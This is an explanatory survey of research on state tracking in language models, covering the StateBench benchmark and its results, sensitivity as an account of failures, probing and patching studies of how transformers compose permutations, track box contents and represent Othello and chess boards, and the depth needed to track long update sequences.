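In November 2026, Jackson Petty, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, who had run the 60-element comparison, published StateBench in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*. The benchmark has one tier for each of the hierarchy's four levels. Every problem gives starting values to 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables, then changes them with 8 to 64,000 assignments. The generator first writes a program for the hardest tier that mixes swaps with 1 to 64 overwrites, then derives the three easier versions from it.

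Each swap uses a temporary variable, so it takes three assignments. The table shows what happens to one swap when a is 8, c is 10, the temporary variable t is 5, and sums are modulo 100.

| Tier | First | Second | Third | a and c afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | t = a | a = c | c = t | 10 and 8 |
| Solvable | t = t + 3 | a = a + 2 | c = c + 98 | 10 and 8 |
| Aperiodic | t = 8 | a = 10 | c = 8 | 10 and 8 |
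| r-trivial | t = 5 | a = 8 | c = 10 | 8 and 10 |

This keeps the number of variables and the positions of the assignments the same across tiers, but it also makes the solvable tier an easy example of its class. Variables in that tier don't depend on each other, and each variable's final value is the last value written to it plus any later increments. A model could therefore pass this tier and still be unable to track three shuffled objects.

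Petty and colleagues trained models with 275 million parameters on problems with 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on problems with up to 64,000. The models had to recognise the correct final state among five candidates, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | r-trivial and aperiodic tiers beyond 256 assignments | General tier up to 256 | General tier beyond 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
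| Transformer without positional encoding | accuracy falls at once | not fully learned | fails |
| Transformer with rotary encoding | accurate to about 10 times the training length | not fully learned | fails |
| Gated DeltaNet, non-negative eigenvalues | perfect | learned | accuracy falls at once |
| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues down to −1 | perfect | learned | accurate to about 10 times the training length |

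Both versions of Gated DeltaNet generalised perfectly on the solvable tier too, while the transformers did not. Hybrids of attention and Gated DeltaNet behaved much like the version of Gated DeltaNet they contained.

On StateBench's general tier, the architectures rank in the order that the circuit theorems suggest, but the theorems do not apply at the lengths tested. A program of 256 assignments contains at most 85 swaps, fewer than the 100 permutations that Liu and colleagues' transformers handled. The main difference may be that those transformers were trained on the state after every step, whereas StateBench's training examples give only the final state. The StateBench transformers did not learn the task, but this does not show that they are unable to express it.

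Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can express the general tier at every length, even with a fixed number of bits. But it lost accuracy beyond roughly 2,500 assignments, so it failed to generalise.

The results on the r-trivial tier are the hardest to explain by expressive power. Even fixed-precision softmax transformers can express every r-trivial task, and many researchers expect transformers to generalise on everything in C-RASP, which includes these tasks. The trained transformers still lost accuracy on programs longer than those in training.

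Making fixed-depth transformers larger doesn't seem to fix their failures at state tracking. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) found that it helped much less on longer inputs than reusing layers did. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), an ordinary transformer gave the correct permutation of five items for 0.85% of lists of 256 swaps, about the same as guessing among the 120 possibilities.

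Petty and colleagues also tested pretrained models without training them on StateBench. The largest were the 7-billion-parameter transformer Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid. Each problem came in six formats, and the reported score was each model's best across them.

- On the r-trivial tier, all the models did well except a transformer with 275 million parameters, which fell to guessing on problems longer than its 8,000-token pretraining texts.
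- On the aperiodic tier, the two 7-billion-parameter models reached only about 90%, and every model got worse as the problems got longer.
- On the general tier, every model was at the level of guessing at every length.

The last result includes Olmo Hybrid, whose Gated DeltaNet layers can perform swaps. Much smaller models of the same design learned the tier when trained on it directly. Pretraining on ordinary text evidently did not teach Olmo Hybrid to use what its architecture can express.

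### Were the frontier models able to reason in writing?

The study's four frontier models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, had to write out the final state instead of choosing it from a list. All four did well on the r-trivial and aperiodic tiers. On the solvable and general tiers, their accuracy fell as the problems grew and reached about zero between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

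The circuit theorem covers only a single pass through the layers, so it applies to these scores only if the models could not write intermediate steps. Petty and colleagues call the four models "reasoning LLMs" but do not report the reasoning setting or the limit on output length.

Lee (2026) supplies some of the missing information in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, which reran three of the models on StateBench problems later in November. The rerun used the original prompt, each provider's default reasoning effort and a limit of 16,384 output tokens. GPT-6 Sol and Luna then got a second attempt at high reasoning effort with four times the token limit.

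| Model, tier and problem length | Right, first limit | Replies cut off | Right among finished replies | Right, high effort and larger limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, solvable, 32,000 tokens | 17 of 30 | 13 | 17 of 17 | not tested |
| Opus 5.5, general, 32,000 tokens | 4 of 30 | 24 | 3 of 6 | not tested |
| GPT-6 Sol, solvable, 32,000 tokens | 1 of 30 | 2 | 1 of 28 | 4 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, general, 32,000 tokens | 0 of 30 | 4 | 0 of 26 | 1 of 30 |
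| GPT-6 Luna, solvable, 16,000 tokens | 1 of 30 | 2 | 1 of 28 | 2 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna, general, 16,000 tokens | 2 of 30 | 0 | 2 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

Opus 5.5's result in the solvable row reflects the output limit, since the model was right every time it finished. On the general tier it finished too few replies to judge. Sol and Luna finished nearly all their replies and had plenty of room to reason, but were almost always wrong. The fixed-depth theorem does not apply to models with that much room to reason, and it would not have predicted the failures on the solvable tier anyway. Both models do well on short problems, so these are failures to generalise to longer inputs.

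Lee's settings make it likely, though not certain, that the models in the original run could also reason. The rerun was small, did not include Gemini 3.8 Flash, and was mainly a test of Lee's own method, in which the model lists the changes in each part of the text and an ordinary program combines them. With this help, the three models scored 29 or 30 out of 30 in every row of the table. They could read the individual updates, so their difficulty was in combining them.

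Some models with reasoning turned on can do this over long lists. Lee also wrote documents in which five people swap rooms 1,000 times. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each gave everyone's final room correctly in all five documents. GPT-6 Luna got none of the documents completely right, and on average it placed fewer people correctly than if it had assumed that nobody moved.

Without written reasoning, language models can fail on even the shortest problems. Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, correctly combined two permutations of five items in 3 of 100 cases, usually repeating the second permutation as its answer. When it could write out steps, it was right in 96. The model had not learned to combine two permutations in a single pass. A limit on expressive power doesn't explain this failure, because S₅ has only 14,400 pairs of permutations and a small transformer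 could store the answer for every pair.

### Wording and sensitivity

Low scores can also come from trouble with a problem's wording rather than an inability to track state. StateBench presents the same problem in six formats: integer code, spreadsheet instructions, painted cubes, people changing rooms, coloured status lights, and "magic numbers" scattered through an essay. The algebra is identical in each, so a theorem about word problems applies equally to all six. Yet small pretrained models were nearly perfect on r-trivial problems in the magic-number format and close to guessing on the same problems as spreadsheets. The 7-billion-parameter models also did better on long problems in the magic-number format.

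A property called sensitivity accounts for more of the results. A function is sensitive to an input if changing that input alone can change the output. Parity is sensitive to every bit, and the word problem of any group is sensitive to every element of the word, because changing one element always changes the product. With overwriting, though, a variable's final value depends only on the last write. As words get longer, the share of elements to which the product is sensitive shrinks towards zero for aperiodic monoids, but not for other monoids.

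In 2024, Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin gave a reason why sensitive functions are hard for transformers to learn. They proved that the weights that compute such a function are isolated, meaning that small changes to them spoil the result. Training is therefore more likely to settle on a less sensitive function. This theory distinguishes overwriting from counting, rather than solvable from non-solvable groups as the circuit theorem does.

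Petty and colleagues measured sensitivity as the share of steps at which changing a variable could alter the final state. The median was 0.08 for both the r-trivial and the aperiodic tier, 0.76 for the solvable tier and 0.75 for the general one. The frontier models likewise did well on the first two tiers and poorly on the last two. Transformers also had trouble with parity and A₄ × Z₅, which fits this pattern even though both problems are in TC⁰. Within the general tier, more sensitive problems were harder, even for models that had learned the tier at the training lengths.

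Models that reason in writing may fail for the simpler reason that each update affecting the answer is another chance for error. Suppose a model handles each update correctly 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, and a problem has 1,000 updates. The model gets the problem right about 92% of the time if only 80 of the updates affect the answer, and about 47% of the time if 750 do.

Problems with very high and very low sensitivity both occur in practice. Petty and colleagues found many of each in CruxEval, a set of short Python functions for testing whether models understand code. Ordering the training problems from least to most sensitive helped little. On the general tier, only transformers with rotary encodings improved, and they improved only slightly and only at the training lengths.

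Sensitivity cannot be the whole explanation. Gated DeltaNet learned the solvable tier perfectly, so sensitive functions are not hard for every architecture. Transformers lost accuracy on long r-trivial programs, where sensitivity is low. The solvable and general tiers are almost equally sensitive, but the directly trained transformers failed on the general tier even at the training lengths, while on the solvable tier they failed to generalise to longer programs. This difference matches the boundary in the circuit theorem. But swaps also make variables depend on one another, which never happens in StateBench's solvable problems, and this could make programs with swaps harder to learn whether or not TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

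## What does a trained transformer compute in place of a running state?

Some transformers track permutations accurately at the lengths they trained on, so some of their internal vectors must contain the answer. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small and usually linear model that takes the vector at one position and layer and predicts a fact, such as which ball is in position 3. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the vector contains that fact.

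A fixed-depth transformer can keep a current state and update it at each token, as an RNN does, only for a limited number of tokens. Each layer reads earlier positions only as the layer below left them, so if the model computes a new state in layer 10, later positions can use it only from layer 11 on. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains that the model must therefore compute each state in a higher layer than the one before it, until it runs out of layers. A 12-layer model could carry a state through about 12 updates in this way. If a probe finds the right state after 100 updates, the model has computed it without updating a state token by token.

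The same problem occurs with ordinary text. Mozer and colleagues describe how Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model, processes the word "bank" in a story about a man with a fishing pole. Its early layers mix the two meanings, and only its deep layers settle on the river bank. When the model processes later words, its early layers cannot use that result, and the model can make mistakes that fit the financial meaning.

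Language models store keys and values for earlier tokens while they generate text. But *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that without this cache, the model would recompute the same keys and values from the tokens.

A recurrent model has a vector that persists. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) compares what a decoder can read from Mamba-2's recurrent state with what it can read from the ordinary output of its layers. In one prompt, Seattle becomes the decoder's top result for the recurrent state at one layer when the model reaches the word "Needle", and it stays there until the prompt ends. In the layer outputs, Seattle falls out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processes "its northern border", then returns at the last word. The recurrent state is storing a fixed fact here rather than tracking a changing state, but a transformer has no equivalent place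 to keep that fact.

### Four ways to compose 100 permutations

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers to output the arrangement of three or five objects after each permutation in a sequence of 100, then examined how the models solved the task. They generated a million sequences and used 90% for training. Most of the models started from Pythia-160M, a small language model pretrained on ordinary text. Li and colleagues considered four methods the models might have used, each of which would leave a different pattern across the layers.

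| Method | How it works | What a probe can read at layer l |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | adds one update per layer | the state after each of the first l updates |
| Parallel | counts over the whole sequence | every state, from some fixed layer on |
| Associative | doubles the stretch of combined updates at each layer | the state after each of the first 2ˡ updates |
| Parity-associative | finds the parity first, then the rest by doubling | as above, plus every state's parity from an early layer on |

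The trained models matched only the last two patterns. They did not simulate the updates one by one or use the parallel method, even for three objects, where two counts are enough. Some models that differed only in the order of their training data learned different methods. A model that uses a method must match its pattern, but a match does not prove that the model uses the method, so the experiments rule out the first two methods more firmly than they establish the other two.

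### One sequence, two methods

Suppose balls 1, 2 and 3 start in the positions that match their numbers. Three digits can describe an update by giving the new positions of the balls in positions 1, 2 and 3. For example, 213 swaps the balls in the first two positions, and 231 moves every ball one place along, with the ball in position 3 going to position 1. An update is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps.

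| Update number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 213 | 231 | 132 | 321 | 213 | 312 | 132 | 231 |
| Parity | odd | even | odd | odd | odd | even | odd | even |

The associative method works like the tree of pairs. At position 8, the first layer combines updates 7 and 8. The second layer gets the product of updates 5 and 6 from position 6, and the third gets the product of the first four updates from position 4. All the other positions do the same for the stretch of updates ending there.

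| Layer | Updates combined | Product | Parity | Contents of position 3 go to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 321 | odd | 1 |
| 1 | 3–4 | 312 | even | 2 |
| 1 | 5–6 | 132 | odd | 2 |
| 1 | 7–8 | 213 | odd | 3 |
| 2 | 1–4 | 213 | odd | 3 |
| 2 | 5–8 | 231 | even | 1 |
| 3 | 1–8 | 321 | odd | 1 |

The final product is 321, so balls 1 and 3 have swapped places. After the second layer, position 8 holds 231, which is the combined effect of updates 5 to 8, not the arrangement of the balls at any time. Position 4 already holds the actual state after update 4 by then, because it combines all the updates from the start.

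The parity-associative method first counts the odd updates. There are five, so the final arrangement is odd and must be 213, 132 or 321. One more fact, such as where ball 3 ends up, determines which of these it is. The model can find ball 3's final position in stages. The first four updates leave ball 3 in position 3, and the last four move the contents of position 3 to position 1. The final arrangement is therefore 321, the only odd arrangement with ball 3 in position 1.

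Combining two stretches sometimes also requires their parities. Updates 1 and 2 move ball 3 to position 1, but the last column for updates 3 and 4 covers only the contents of position 3. Updates 3 and 4 together are even and send position 3 to position 2, so their combined permutation must be 312, which sends position 1 back to position 3. This is only one possible way to carry out the second part. Li and colleagues do not specify the rule, because different runs seemed to represent the remaining information differently.

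### Probes, patches and attention

In every trained model, the accuracy of the state probe rose roughly exponentially with depth, as both doubling methods predict. The parity probe succeeded within the early layers of the parity-first models, but only at the last layer or not at all in the associative models. Around the second layer of the parity-first models for three objects, the state probe gave the correct arrangement a probability of about one third, as expected if the vector contained only the parity.

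The vectors for the six arrangements of three objects formed a triangular prism in these models. One direction separated the odd arrangements from the even ones, and the other two separated the arrangements into three pairs, each with one odd and one even member. The pairing varied between runs.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. Li and colleagues changed the first update of a sequence, which changed the answer, and ran the model on the altered sequence. At one layer, they replaced the vectors at positions 1 through t with those from the original run. If this restored the original answer, the replaced vectors carried the effect of the first update. In the eight-update example, if the model uses the associative method, replacing position 1 should be enough before the first layer. After each successive layer, the replacement should have to extend to position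 2, then 4, then 8, because later positions now carry the effect of the first update. The associative models showed this doubling pattern over 100 positions.

The parity-first models showed the same pattern when the altered update had the same parity as the original. When it had the opposite parity, replacing part of the sequence in the middle layers moved the prediction only partway, towards answers with the wrong parity. The models evidently computed parity separately, in about layers 3 to 5.

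Their attention patterns also fit this. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd updates than to even ones. The highest scores in the parity-first models were 90.1% for three objects and 83.6% for five. In the associative models, no head scored above 6%. The strongest attention links in those models formed a rough tree with some crossing links, perhaps because trees for different positions overlapped.

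Parity is a natural first step for five objects because it is the only part of the S₅ word problem that shallow circuits are known to compute. A circuit that computes the parity and guesses the rest is right 1 time in 60, compared with 1 in 120 by guessing alone. *Ceiling of a Task* proves that shallow circuits cannot do much better on random words if non-uniform TC⁰ does not contain NC¹.

### Which method generalises, and which does a model learn?

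Both kinds of model were accurate up to roughly the length of their training sequences and then got worse quickly, but the associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. The parity-first models still got parity right at lengths where they had begun to get the full arrangement wrong, while the associative models began to fail on both at the same length.

In another experiment, five models were trained on sequences that lengthened in stages, from 10 updates to 25, 50 and 100. All five handled 25 updates perfectly, but only the two that became associative generalised from 25 to 50. Li and colleagues suspect that the parity-first models complete the answer with a brittle rule or partly from memory.

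The architecture and starting weights influenced the method more than model size did. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-first methods, whether or not they had been pretrained. Pythia models usually learned the associative one if they started from pretrained weights and the parity-first one if they started from random weights.

Li and colleagues could also control which method a model learned. Training a model on parity first made it learn the parity-first method, even when it was a pretrained Pythia model that would normally have learned the associative one. Pretraining on artificial documents that each favoured certain permutations always led to the associative method, but pretraining on documents of random permutations had no effect. The effect therefore came from statistical structure in the text, which is also common in ordinary language.

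*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason for combining in stages. It proves that a two-layer feed-forward network needs a number of hidden units exponential in the number of updates, k, to learn the task perfectly, whereas about log k layers are enough to combine neighbours in pairs. It also shows that two-layer networks learn a group one algebraic component at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs represent the group's elements. Parity is one such component, so pretraining, by changing the input vectors, might affect whether a model learns parity early. The theorem does not cover transformers, though.

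The doubling method itself can work on longer sequences. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) tests a model with this kind of combination built into its design. On S₅, the model had a very low error rate well beyond its training lengths, while GPT-2 did not. An ordinary transformer has to learn each round of combination in a separate layer, and training on sequences of 100 updates does not require it to learn an eighth round.

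### Boxes in pretrained models

Li and colleagues' models had to report the arrangement after every update, so they needed a complete state at every position. A language model reading a story usually doesn't need one. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied Kim and Schuster's box task. The text in this task describes the contents of seven boxes, then describes objects entering, leaving or moving between them, and ends by asking about one box.

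Two kinds of linear probe were trained on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the last word before the answer. One kind predicted which box each object was in, and its accuracy stayed below 0.3 for objects in the text. The other predicted only whether an object was in the queried box, and its accuracy reached nearly 0.9, where guessing gives 0.5. Earlier contents of that box did not show up in earlier layers, so the model was not replaying the changes in order. It seems to have gathered the relevant information in parallel once it reached the question.

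The shortcut causes mistakes because, when the text describes removing an object from a box, the model marks the object as removed regardless of which box it was. Tang and colleagues used this to predict three kinds of error. The table gives the share of prompts on which the model wrongly left out the object.

| Prompt | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Removes an object from a box it is not in | 84% | 49% |
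| Removes one of two identical objects from its box | 56% | 27% |
| Removes an object, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark at one layer of CodeLlama brought the object back in 66% of the failures of the first kind and 73% of the second, but only 24% of the third, where the model also has to get the order of events right.

Tang and colleagues think their models differ from Li and colleagues' because the box instructions name the objects being moved, which may make it less necessary for a model to track every change. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used an instruction that doesn't name the objects, "Swap the items of Box S and Box R". Gemma and Llama models still did not seem to build a new list of contents after the swap. When asked about Box R, they redirected the lookup to the text's first description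 of Box S and retrieved the object from there.

In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to get 89% of answers right, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. But the main experiments involve only one swap, which a single redirection can handle. A long chain of swaps would require either many redirections in order or a way to combine them first, and combining them is the word problem.

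These models do store some information before they read the question. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) shows this with stories in which two characters each fill a container. The models store a link between character, container and contents at the word for the contents. In one test of Llama 3 70B, the first drink was beer, the second was coffee, and the correct answer was coffee. Prakash and colleagues replaced the vector at the last word with one from another story, where the answer was its first drink, tea. When they did this between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", so the vector at those layers pointed to the first drink without containing the word "tea". After layer 56, the same replacement produced "tea".

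Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, found more preparation in a 12-layer transformer trained on programs with lines such as `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, where the last line queries one variable's value. The value moved along the chain of assignments over roughly layers 6 to 9, although the model also kept a cruder rule that favoured the first line. Wu and colleagues conclude from their probes that the model tracks only what the answer requires, not the complete program state. But the vectors at an assignment cannot depend on a later query, so the model must also start to resolve other chains of the same form.

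### The Othello board

Board games provide the best evidence that a transformer represents a whole situation. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT in 2023 to predict legal moves from lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a board. They could recover the full board from the model's vectors using probes. When they edited those vectors to match a different board, the model predicted moves legal on the new board.

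The original probes were non-linear, so the probe itself might have computed the board, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions. Neel Nanda and colleagues largely answered this concern by showing that a linear probe is enough if it classifies pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven different language models learned the board layout. In *MetaOthello* (2026), edits could steer models trained on a mixture of rule sets even when the probe came from a different rule set.

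*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the original findings as evidence that the model maintains an internal board. Those findings show that the model has a board at each move and uses it, but not that it carries the board from one move to the next. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), the board forms gradually over many layers, so the early layers at move 21 cannot start from the finished board of move 20. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) mentions that a weaker linear board representation appears even in a transformer with one layer and one head. That transformer cannot read an earlier board, because its only attention layer receives only the moves.

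Chess gives a less favourable result. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers and had an adversary play legal moves chosen to provoke illegal replies. Models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves more than 99.7% of the time on ordinary test games, yet the adversary found errors in all of them. In one test, the adversary chose moves to make the board decoded from the model's vectors as inaccurate as possible. For the three largest datasets and standard training, the decoded board allowed the model's illegal move in only 14% to 19% of cases, so the model usually made a move that the decoded board ruled out.

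Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has little or no causal role in most of their models. But their probes read only the final layer, where the board may remain after earlier layers have used it. The Othello edits spanned several layers, so the two results don't directly conflict.

### Is the state maintained or rebuilt?

There is evidence that some transformers represent the current situation, but not that they maintain it as a running state. How much they represent seems to depend on what training requires at each position. In Othello, almost any square may affect which moves are legal next, and Li and colleagues' models had to output the full arrangement every time. A story about seven boxes rarely requires the contents of all seven at once, and pretrained models seem to work out mainly the contents the question asks about.

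"Rebuilt" is also only partly accurate, because a model using the associative method reuses products that earlier positions have already computed instead of starting from the raw updates at every position. The language models similarly reuse links they stored while reading. But the associative model has no complete state that it can keep updating at the same depth.

The box results also rest partly on a negative finding from linear probes, which can miss information. Some of Li and colleagues' associative models never encoded parity linearly, although they output the exact arrangement, which determines the parity. CodeLlama might hold the contents of every box in a form Tang and colleagues' probes could not read. The errors they predicted and Oh and Demberg's patching results make this less likely, since neither depends on a probe for the complete state.

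### What a short test leaves open

A probe that succeeds on short sequences shows that the layers below it are enough for those lengths. Showing that the model uses the information requires patching or editing, and the same layer may not hold the state for longer inputs. By layer 4, for example, the associative method has combined at most 16 updates. A probe there could be perfect on sequences of up to 16 updates, but after 100 updates the same vector would describe only the last 16.

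The probe might give no sign of the failure. In the eight-update example, a probe trained at layer 2 on the first four positions would learn to read a three-digit arrangement. At position 8 it would return 231, a possible arrangement, when the correct one is 321. Real models may encode a partial product differently from a finished state, which might make the probe's output look less certain. Only a test at the longer length can establish whether it does.

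Probing the last layer doesn't solve this problem. Twelve rounds of doubling could in principle cover 4,096 updates, but the models that Li and colleagues trained on 100 updates failed far sooner. Many of the chess models likewise became very unreliable soon after 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models have no abstract board independent of game length. Another possible cause is that the encodings for later positions in the sequence were never trained, as in Liu and colleagues' models.

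## How much extra depth does state tracking need?

A fixed-depth transformer that combines updates in rounds, doubling the span covered each time, runs out of layers when the list is long enough. The method needs only one more round each time the list doubles in length, so depth proportional to log n is enough to track state over n updates. The depth needed in practice depends on how many layers each round takes and whether the model learns the method in training.

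### Eight updates in three rounds

Liu and colleagues build the tree of pairs into a transformer that outputs the state after every update. Each token is one update, and its vector initially stores only that update. In round k, each token attends to the token 2ᵏ⁻¹ places back, copies the product stored there, and multiplies it by its own product in the feed-forward network. If there is no token that far back, the token keeps its current product. The table shows which updates each token has combined.

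| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| After round 1 | 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 |
| After round 2 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–5 | 3–6 | 4–7 | 5–8 |
| After round 3 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–5 | 1–6 | 1–7 | 1–8 |

Token 8 copies from token 7, then token 6, then token 4, as in the earlier example with three objects.

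The method also works for updates that aren't permutations, because a vector can store any update as a list of where each state goes, and combining such lists is associative. Transformers with depth proportional to log T can therefore simulate any finite-state machine on inputs of length T. For a machine with q states, the vectors need a width proportional to q and the feed-forward networks need a width proportional to q².

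It depends on storing updates instead of states. A model that stored only the current state could use fewer layers by applying several updates in each. It could process 100 permutations in ten layers, for example, by applying ten per layer. But unless the model used the structure of the group, each layer would need a width of about 120¹⁰, or 6 × 10²⁰.

### One block for every length

The weights in Liu and colleagues' construction depend on the input length. Their proof also needs special positional encodings and leaves out the step that adds a layer's input to its output. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, removed these restrictions with a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers repeatedly. Only the number of loops depends on the input length.

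A reused block can't look back a fixed number of places, because the right distance changes each round. Looking back four places, for example, is right only in round 3. Merrill and Sabharwal make the same instruction work in every round by having tokens drop out. All tokens start active. In each round, every active token multiplies its product by that of the nearest active token before it, and then every other active token drops out, starting with the first. With eight updates, tokens 2, 4, 6 and 8 are still active after round 1, tokens 4 and 8 after round 2, and token 8 after round 3.

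Whether a token stays active depends on whether the number of active tokens up to and including it is even. Checking this takes most of the layers, because it uses the same seven-layer block for remainders as the counters in solvable monoids. The block first computes whether each token's position is odd or even, and a token with count c then retrieves the answer from position c. The last of the seven layers erases the intermediate results so that the next loop can reuse the space.

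An end marker collects any products left over when the length is not a power of 2. With six updates, tokens 2, 4 and 6 are active after round 1. Token 6 is the third of these, so it drops out in round 2, and the end marker takes its product of updates 5 and 6. In round 3, the marker combines this with the product of updates 1 to 4.

The whole model has 8 layers per round and 9 at the end. If the layers don't have to share weights, each one can have its round number built in, which removes the need for most of the check. A list of n updates then needs

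4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 updates and 80 layers for 262,144. Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000, which ignores the rounding. Like the single-model construction for solvable monoids, both versions use averaging hard attention.

Doubling can also decide whether a graph with n nodes contains a path from one given node to another, which is a harder problem. The model starts with the pairs of nodes joined by an edge. In each round, it adds the pair (i, j) if, for some node k, it has already found both (i, k) and (k, j). This doubles the length of path it can detect. Each round takes two layers, one to check every triple (i, k, j) and one to check whether any k worked for each pair. The ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds therefore take 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, and the model needs 18 more, for a total of 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18.

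Graph connectivity is complete for NL, a class that contains both L and NC¹, when nodes may have any number of outgoing edges. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion nodes. But their construction uses a blank token for every triple of nodes, or about 10²⁸ tokens for that graph. Even 128 nodes, the limit for 32 layers, would take more than two million. The construction also needs some attention heads to read later tokens, which the decoders in most language models cannot do.

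### Depth against width

Making the model wider is a poor substitute for making it deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer of fixed depth stays in TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with n, and Svete and colleagues reach the same conclusion. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, the width needed for S₅ therefore grows faster than any polynomial. For a sense of scale, a lookup table of all products of two permutations in S₅ has 14,400 rows, and one for products of four has 207 million.

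Merrill and Sabharwal also measured the effect of depth and width by training ordinary transformers, without loops, on A₅. The models had to output the running product at every token. Training directly on long sequences failed, so the sequences started at length 2 and doubled in stages. For each model, Merrill and Sabharwal recorded the last token at which it was still at least 95% accurate, and they kept the best of several runs at each size. Two formulas fitted the results closely:

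d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7.

Here n is the length the model can handle, d is the number of layers in models of width 512, and w is the width of models with 6 layers. The table gives the lengths these formulas predict for some of the sizes tested.

| Layers, at width 512 | Length | Width, with 6 layers | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 | 128 | 9 |
| 12 | 55 | 256 | 16 |
| 18 | 132 | 512 | 23 |
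| 24 | 313 | 1,024 | 30 |

Doubling the width from 512 to 1,024 roughly quadruples the weights in each layer and raises the length from 23 to 30. Going from 6 layers to 24 adds about as many weights but raises the length to 313. By the second formula, a 6-layer model would need a width of about 700 trillion to match that. The data cover only four widths and lengths up to about 30, which is too little to support that extrapolation, but depth was clearly the better use of weights in this range.

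Merrill and Sabharwal point out that 4.8 layers per doubling is close to the 4 in their construction. This is only weak evidence that the trained models use the same method, because the models do far better than the construction at these sizes. With 24 layers, the construction handles only 16 updates.

The number of layers needed per doubling of sequence length also varies between experiments. In *Ceiling of a Task*, small transformers tracked products of about 8 A₅ elements with 2 layers, 30 with 4 and 110 with 8, so each doubling took about one extra layer at first and two later. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) takes Merrill and Sabharwal's results as a sign that logarithmic depth may be necessary for training as well as sufficient in theory.

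### What looped transformers learn

A looped transformer could use the doubling method at every length, but trained models tend to learn a slower one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained looped transformers to output every running product in a group. The models solved the sequence from the left, and each loop extended the solved part by a constant number of tokens. On S₄, that number was one when training allowed one loop per token and four when it allowed one loop per four tokens. In general, the models learned to go only about as fast as their training required.

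Training with only about log₂ n loops did not produce doubling. Most S₄ models still advanced by about two tokens per loop, which is too slow for long inputs. Ordinary transformers do learn to combine permutations in doubling stages, so reusing the weights seems to affect which method a model learns.

Extra loops helped these models because they had learned a slow method. On sequences of 32 elements, small S₄ models trained with about log₂ n loops got 69% of the products right with 8 loops and 97% with 16. Accuracy fell to 78% with 48 loops, so a model also has to stop at the right time.

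Zhang and colleagues found S₅ harder to learn than A₅, although the two groups' word problems are equally hard for circuits. With one loop per token, 8 of 22 runs learned A₅. No run learned S₅ with the usual gradual lengthening of sequences, but all ten runs that first trained for a long time on pairs of permutations did. They attribute the difference to the size of the multiplication table, which has 3,600 entries for A₅ and 14,400 for S₅. The circuit theorem doesn't imply failure on either group, because the number of loops grew with the input.

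Looping helps models generalise to longer inputs, up to a point. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* trained models on 2 to 10 swaps of five coloured balls and ran the looped models for one loop per swap. The table shows how often the models got all five balls right on longer lists of swaps.

| Model | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1-layer block, looped | 90.6% | 4.6% |
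| 7 separate layers | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Wider 4-layer block, looped | 99.4% | 35.1% |
| 12 separate layers, equally wide | 38.1% | 0.0% |

On lists of 40 to 80 swaps, even the best looped models scored close to chance. The models ran more loops on these lists, so a shortage of depth cannot explain the failure.

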